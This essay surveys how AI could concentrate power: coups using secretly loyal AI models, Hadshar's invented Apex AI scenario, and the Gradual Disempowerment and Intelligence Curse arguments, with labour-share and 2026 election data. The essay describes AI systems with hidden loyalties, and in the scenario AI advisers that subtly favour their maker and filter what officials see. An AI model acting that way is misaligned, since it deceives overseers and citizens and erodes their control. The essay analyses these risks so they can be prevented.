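Competition among AI developers is an obstacle to a coup. A government that buys models from several companies can use them to check each other's work, so a plotter would have to build a secret loyalty into all of them. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, so no chief executive has a decisive lead. But a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead quickly, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says one company more likely than not will.

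Competition among AI suppliers offers much less protection against a head of state. If the law allows a president to demand obedient robots, he can demand them from five suppliers as easily as from one. Having several suppliers would protect the country only if some of them refused.

Armies may also automate slowly, because generals are cautious about weapons they don't understand. The paper predicts that competition between countries will overcome this, as commanders come to see refusing faster, cheaper systems as irresponsible. Caution can also fade gradually. US policy requires a human in the loop, but FAI expects people to hand over more decisions each time AI becomes faster and more reliable, until the human approves whatever appears on the screen. A coup wouldn't have to wait for full automation. If a tenth of an army can win while the rest does nothing, a tenth made up of robots might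 win too. Rules are therefore still needed if adoption is slow, though there would be more time to write them.

The hardest objection is that a leader who wants to seize power will first remove the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that this could happen but give reasons to set them up anyway. Removing the safeguards would harm other powerful people, who might resist. A safeguard that costs little is hard to attack as wasteful. Many leaders who would never plan a coup might still seize power if it were easy, and safeguards can keep it from becoming easy. And as long as no powerful person knows who will be in a position to seize power, they all have an interest in rules that prevent it.

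The paper treats contracts as an especially promising safeguard, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon dispute is a discouraging test, since the government punished Anthropic for holding out and soon found other suppliers. A contract limits a government only if the government has no acceptable alternative, or if a law requires every supplier to include the same limit. Laws are harder to escape, because a president would need the legislature's help to change them or would have to break them openly, which would at least warn everyone else.

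If a corporate coup looked plausible, the obvious way for a head of state to prevent it would be to put the leading AI companies under government command. Some people already favour a single national AI project for other reasons, such as better protection against foreign spies and less pressure to cut corners on safety. But a single project would give the officials in charge exclusive access to the strongest models, leave no rival able to check those models for secret loyalties, and make the army dependent on one supplier.

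The paper therefore advises against merging AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary. If a merger happens, it recommends that the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several organisations sell access to its models. A president who really feared a corporate coup could accept those conditions and still stop one. If the president rejected them and kept sole control of the models, the country would face the risk of a coup by its own government instead of by a chief executive.

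## Concentration without a coup: when governments and firms no longer need most people

A coup breaks the law, and most people eventually notice it. Power could also end up with a few people through mergers, contracts and elections that all look normal. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, describes how this could happen in an article on extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, published the article in April 2025 and updated it that December.

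### Hadshar's scenario, from 2029 to 2035

The companies and institutions in the scenario are invented. 80,000 Hours tells it in three stages, which contain these steps:

1. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The AI starts to improve itself rapidly, but competitors, including some in China, do the same within months.
2. The US government fears that China will overtake it. It puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.
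3. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income.
4. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, which would control 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake. The proposal quietly dies.
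5. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives' AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members see. The executives could seize control openly but have no need to.

The council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models can't detect. But Apex would have great influence even if its systems were unbiased, because it supplies the forecasts and the president has no better source for a second opinion. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments for it, since most of those advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models.

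The scenario depends on some unlikely events. The economy triples between 2029 and 2035, which means growing by 20% a year, and no large economy has done that for so long. The government also has to merge competing developers into one project, which the paper on coups advises against. If the developers stayed separate, a president could ask a competitor to check Apex's forecasts.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version that doesn't need a council. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe, and voters go along with this because they are getting rich. This version is harder to dismiss because it has no single step that an opponent could try to stop.

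A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Hadshar considers this speculative. The company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. Today no country produces more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in an amount equal to about 0.6% of it.

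### Two explanations of why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without an ambitious executive or a sudden advance in AI. It starts by observing that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also serve people because they can't run without people's work, taxes and purchases.

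If AI did this work, institutions would no longer have a practical need for people, and people would have less influence as voters and consumers. Workers without wages can't buy much, and officials who rely on AI to write and interpret laws may not understand what they are passing. Competition would drive the change because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind other countries.

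Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas that ruin the people who believe them tend to disappear along with those people. If AI systems created ideas and passed them on to each other, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem from one to the other. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose influence. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction plausible.

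Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil needs a road from the well to the port, but it has little financial reason to build schools.

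Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring junior employees, then by laying off the ones they have, and eventually by doing without most managers. A common reply is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but they doubt that a state would keep paying for schools when educated citizens no longer brought in revenue.

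| | Hadshar's scenario | Gradual disempowerment | The intelligence curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A lead in AI, combined with wealth and control of information | Competition to replace people in every institution | Income that no longer comes from people |
| Who holds power in the end | A few executives | Possibly no human at all | States, and the owners of AI, land and energy |
| Does it help to spread AI widely? | Yes, where it is safe | Only partly, since everyone feels the same pressure to hand over decisions | Yes, this is a central remedy |

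The accounts disagree most about who would hold power in the end. Drago and Laine expect people to control the powerful organisations, at least for a while, so they want more people to own and use AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top could lose their influence, because a chief executive who overruled the AI too often would lose to competitors. If that is right, many companies with their own AI could drift away from human interests just as easily as a few could.

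### A state that taxes wages and a state that taxes AI firms

An example with invented figures shows the financial incentive. Two governments each raise $100 billion a year. The first gets most of it from taxes on wages, and the second gets most from three AI firms that pay $30 billion each. Both are considering cutting $10 billion a year from schools and clinics. After some years, the cut would make workers less skilled and less healthy, and wages would fall by a quarter.

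| Billions of dollars a year | Wage state | AI state |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 80 | 10 |
| Taxes on three AI firms | 0 | 90 |
| Other taxes | 20 | 0 |
| Saved by the cut | 10 | 10 |
| Wage taxes lost because of the cut | 20 | 2.5 |
| Net effect on the budget | −10 | +7.5 |

The wage state loses money by neglecting its citizens, while the AI state gains money. The cut starts to pay once wage taxes bring in less than $40 billion, or 40% of revenue, so a state could face this temptation before it was fully automated. A one-month general strike would cost the wage state about $6.7 billion in wage taxes but the AI state only $0.8 billion, assuming the AI firms kept running. The AI state would lose $30 billion if one of its three firms moved abroad, so its finance minister would have good reason to give the firms priority over the teachers' union.

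The comparison with oil is also weakest here. An oil field can't be moved, and in many oil states the government owns it. AI firms are private and could move some of their business, which gives them some leverage over a government. The government has leverage over them too, since data centres are hard to move and officials can block products, as Anthropic found in 2026.

The example leaves out elections. A government that expects to be voted out for closing schools won't care much about a gain of $7.5 billion. Elections protect citizens in both the wage state and the AI state, but only the wage state also has a budgetary reason to protect them.

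### What happened in oil states

Researchers disagree about whether rulers with oil income will buy their people's loyalty with generous welfare or keep the money and neglect everyone else. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found an example of each. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

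Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. This fits Drago and Laine's claim that leaders respond to threats as well as revenue. But Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an automated autocracy, because surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. There is little evidence for this so far. Police facial recognition seems to have reduced local unrest in China, but a change of policy still followed the 2022 protests.

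Norway is the most encouraging exception. It gets about 30% of government revenue from oil, and its people are among the richest in the world. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, long before it discovered oil. Its success seems to be more than luck. In a 2019 study, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. The resource curse is therefore a better warning for weak democracies and autocracies than for established democracies such as Norway's neighbours.

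However, Norway still raises about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and even Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 75% of revenue, needs people to produce the oil and protect its rulers. No oil state has tried to do without its population, so these countries can't show what would happen if one did. They show only that governments tend to neglect people more as they need them less, and that strong institutions can prevent this when governments still need people to some extent.

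### Are American workers losing their share?

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US output had stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Official figures that count income differently are lower and falling. Workers received 52.9% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since that series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929.

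The theories predict this decline, but most of it happened before AI. The broader measure peaked at about 58% around 1970 and fell for decades as unions shrank and factories moved abroad. The total fall was 8.4 percentage points, or 0.15 points a year, and at that pace workers' share would take more than 300 years to reach zero. AI may have made the latest drop steeper, but researchers would need to see several more years of unusually fast decline to distinguish its effect from the older causes.

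Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, it would be a much clearer sign than a falling labour share, because governments themselves would have begun to depend more on companies and less on their people.

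Companies also still need people as customers. Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertisers, who would stop paying to reach people with no money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of the US economy, so a company that dismissed its workers would rely on other companies to keep theirs. Production could in theory shift to goods that firms and governments buy from each other, such as data centres and weapons, but the shift would have to be enormous before companies could ignore consumers.

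### Competition between AI developers

The leading developers remain close in capability, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are Chinese and only months behind. A developer that raised its prices sharply would lose customers to the others. This competition is a serious problem for Hadshar's scenario, in which two companies control most of the computing power and the public gets only inferior models. It also weakens the comparison with oil, whose owners can limit supply to keep the price up.

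One company could still pull ahead, and anyone who downloads a model would need many expensive chips to run millions of copies of it. But in the present market, a government has many suppliers to tax, and citizens have a choice of AI advisers.

Competition does much less to protect workers. If ten developers offer a model that can do an accountant's job, the price falls and more firms replace their accountants. The profits may go to thousands of firms instead of three, but the accountants still lose their wages. Cheap, widely available AI is therefore evidence against the prediction that a handful of executives will rule, but it does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

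### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, each loss of influence leads to another, and nobody organises effectively against it. Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Similarly, people who expect to lose their jobs may form movements and demand new laws long before AI can replace them.

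The criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. They expect companies to spend some of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Jedlička predicts conflict and sudden changes of direction, which could lead to a harsher state as well as a fairer economy.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave an early indication of which side was stronger. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it helped, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A closely linked group spent $4.8 million trying to save a Republican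 senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, but the senator lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by the industry's group, Leading the Future, won their races, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, a group that favours stricter rules. That count is misleading because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* described the same pattern in March, when the group spent almost $750,000 on a Texas candidate who won his primary outright.

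The industry's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary by about four points after Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. It is hard to say how much the money mattered. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that groups on Bores's side spent well over twice as much, and that the winner had at least $10 million in support from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The victory also drew strong protests from OpenAI's employees, and because the company still needs them, they were able to make Brockman drop a planned donation of $25 million.

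One election proves little about whether voters can restrain AI companies. Democrats had a strong national advantage for many reasons besides AI. Public First got part of its more than $63 million from Anthropic, so some races were partly a contest between two groups of AI donors. Nearly all these voters also lived in an economy that still ran on human work, while the theories are about what politicians would do once it no longer did.

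Winning seats is also easier than passing laws. Democrats on the tax-writing committees have made AI and data-centre taxes a priority, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), but most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them until January 2029. So an industry that only wants to block new rules needs far fewer allies than its opponents do.

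### Shared ownership and new jobs

If profits replace wages, people could live on a share of the profits. Bores proposed paying citizens from a fund based on AI use and on equity in frontier AI firms. The largest existing example of shared ownership is Norway's national fund, which is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. At an assumed return of 3% a year, it would pay each Norwegian about $9,000, a useful supplement to a salary but too little to replace one. Paying 340 million Americans the same amount each would require a fund of about $100 trillion.

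The money would also have to stay out of politicians' control. A government that runs the fund can threaten to cut payments, and Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence. Shares that each person owns directly would be safer, though many people would probably sell them in a bad year. Even ownership may not preserve influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position.

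Past automation created new jobs as it removed old ones. Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could also displace 6–7% of jobs while creating others, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). If so, governments would still need their workers. But earlier machines did particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI eventually does every task. In one version, wages rise at first, because people are still essential for the remaining work, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore be good for workers but wouldn't rule out a later collapse.

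### The remedies and their weaknesses

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much of national output comes from AI and how many major business decisions it makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule the more it costs them, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that does not. A tax on AI firms would also make the government depend on them, as in the worked example. They admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

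Drago and Laine would rather build technology that keeps people useful, such as tools that help a person work instead of agents that replace them, and models that people can run and adapt themselves. Eventually each person would have an AI agent that earned money for them, and the government would tax the person's income instead of the agent's activities. The government would then nominally depend on its citizens for tax revenue again. But if the agent earned as much for a sick or uneducated owner, the government could still save money by closing schools. Drago and Laine hope that agents will need their owners' judgement and local knowledge, in which case education would keep some of its value.

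Spreading powerful AI also helps criminals, and a disaster would give governments a reason to centralise the technology. The two authors therefore want stronger defences first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They admit that tools that help people do their work can't protect jobs forever and may mostly benefit the most talented.

Drago and Laine may also have less time than they thought. They counted on at least a few years in which people working with AI would beat AI alone, and hoped to use those years to spread ownership and build political support. When they wrote in April 2025, the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. METR's figures for March 2025 to November 2026 imply a doubling about every four months, although METR had changed some of the tasks.

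Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours adds measures such as stronger protection for whistleblowers, more data centres in democracies outside the United States, and AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Some of these could backfire. More government control over AI companies makes it harder for an executive to take power but easier for an official to do so. Publicity about the danger might also persuade ambitious people to act before their rivals do.

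Requiring companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it carries less of that risk, because a would-be ruler gains little from such a rule. The rule would also be much easier to introduce now than in the example's AI state, because governments still get most of their revenue from people who work, and AI companies still employ people who can refuse.
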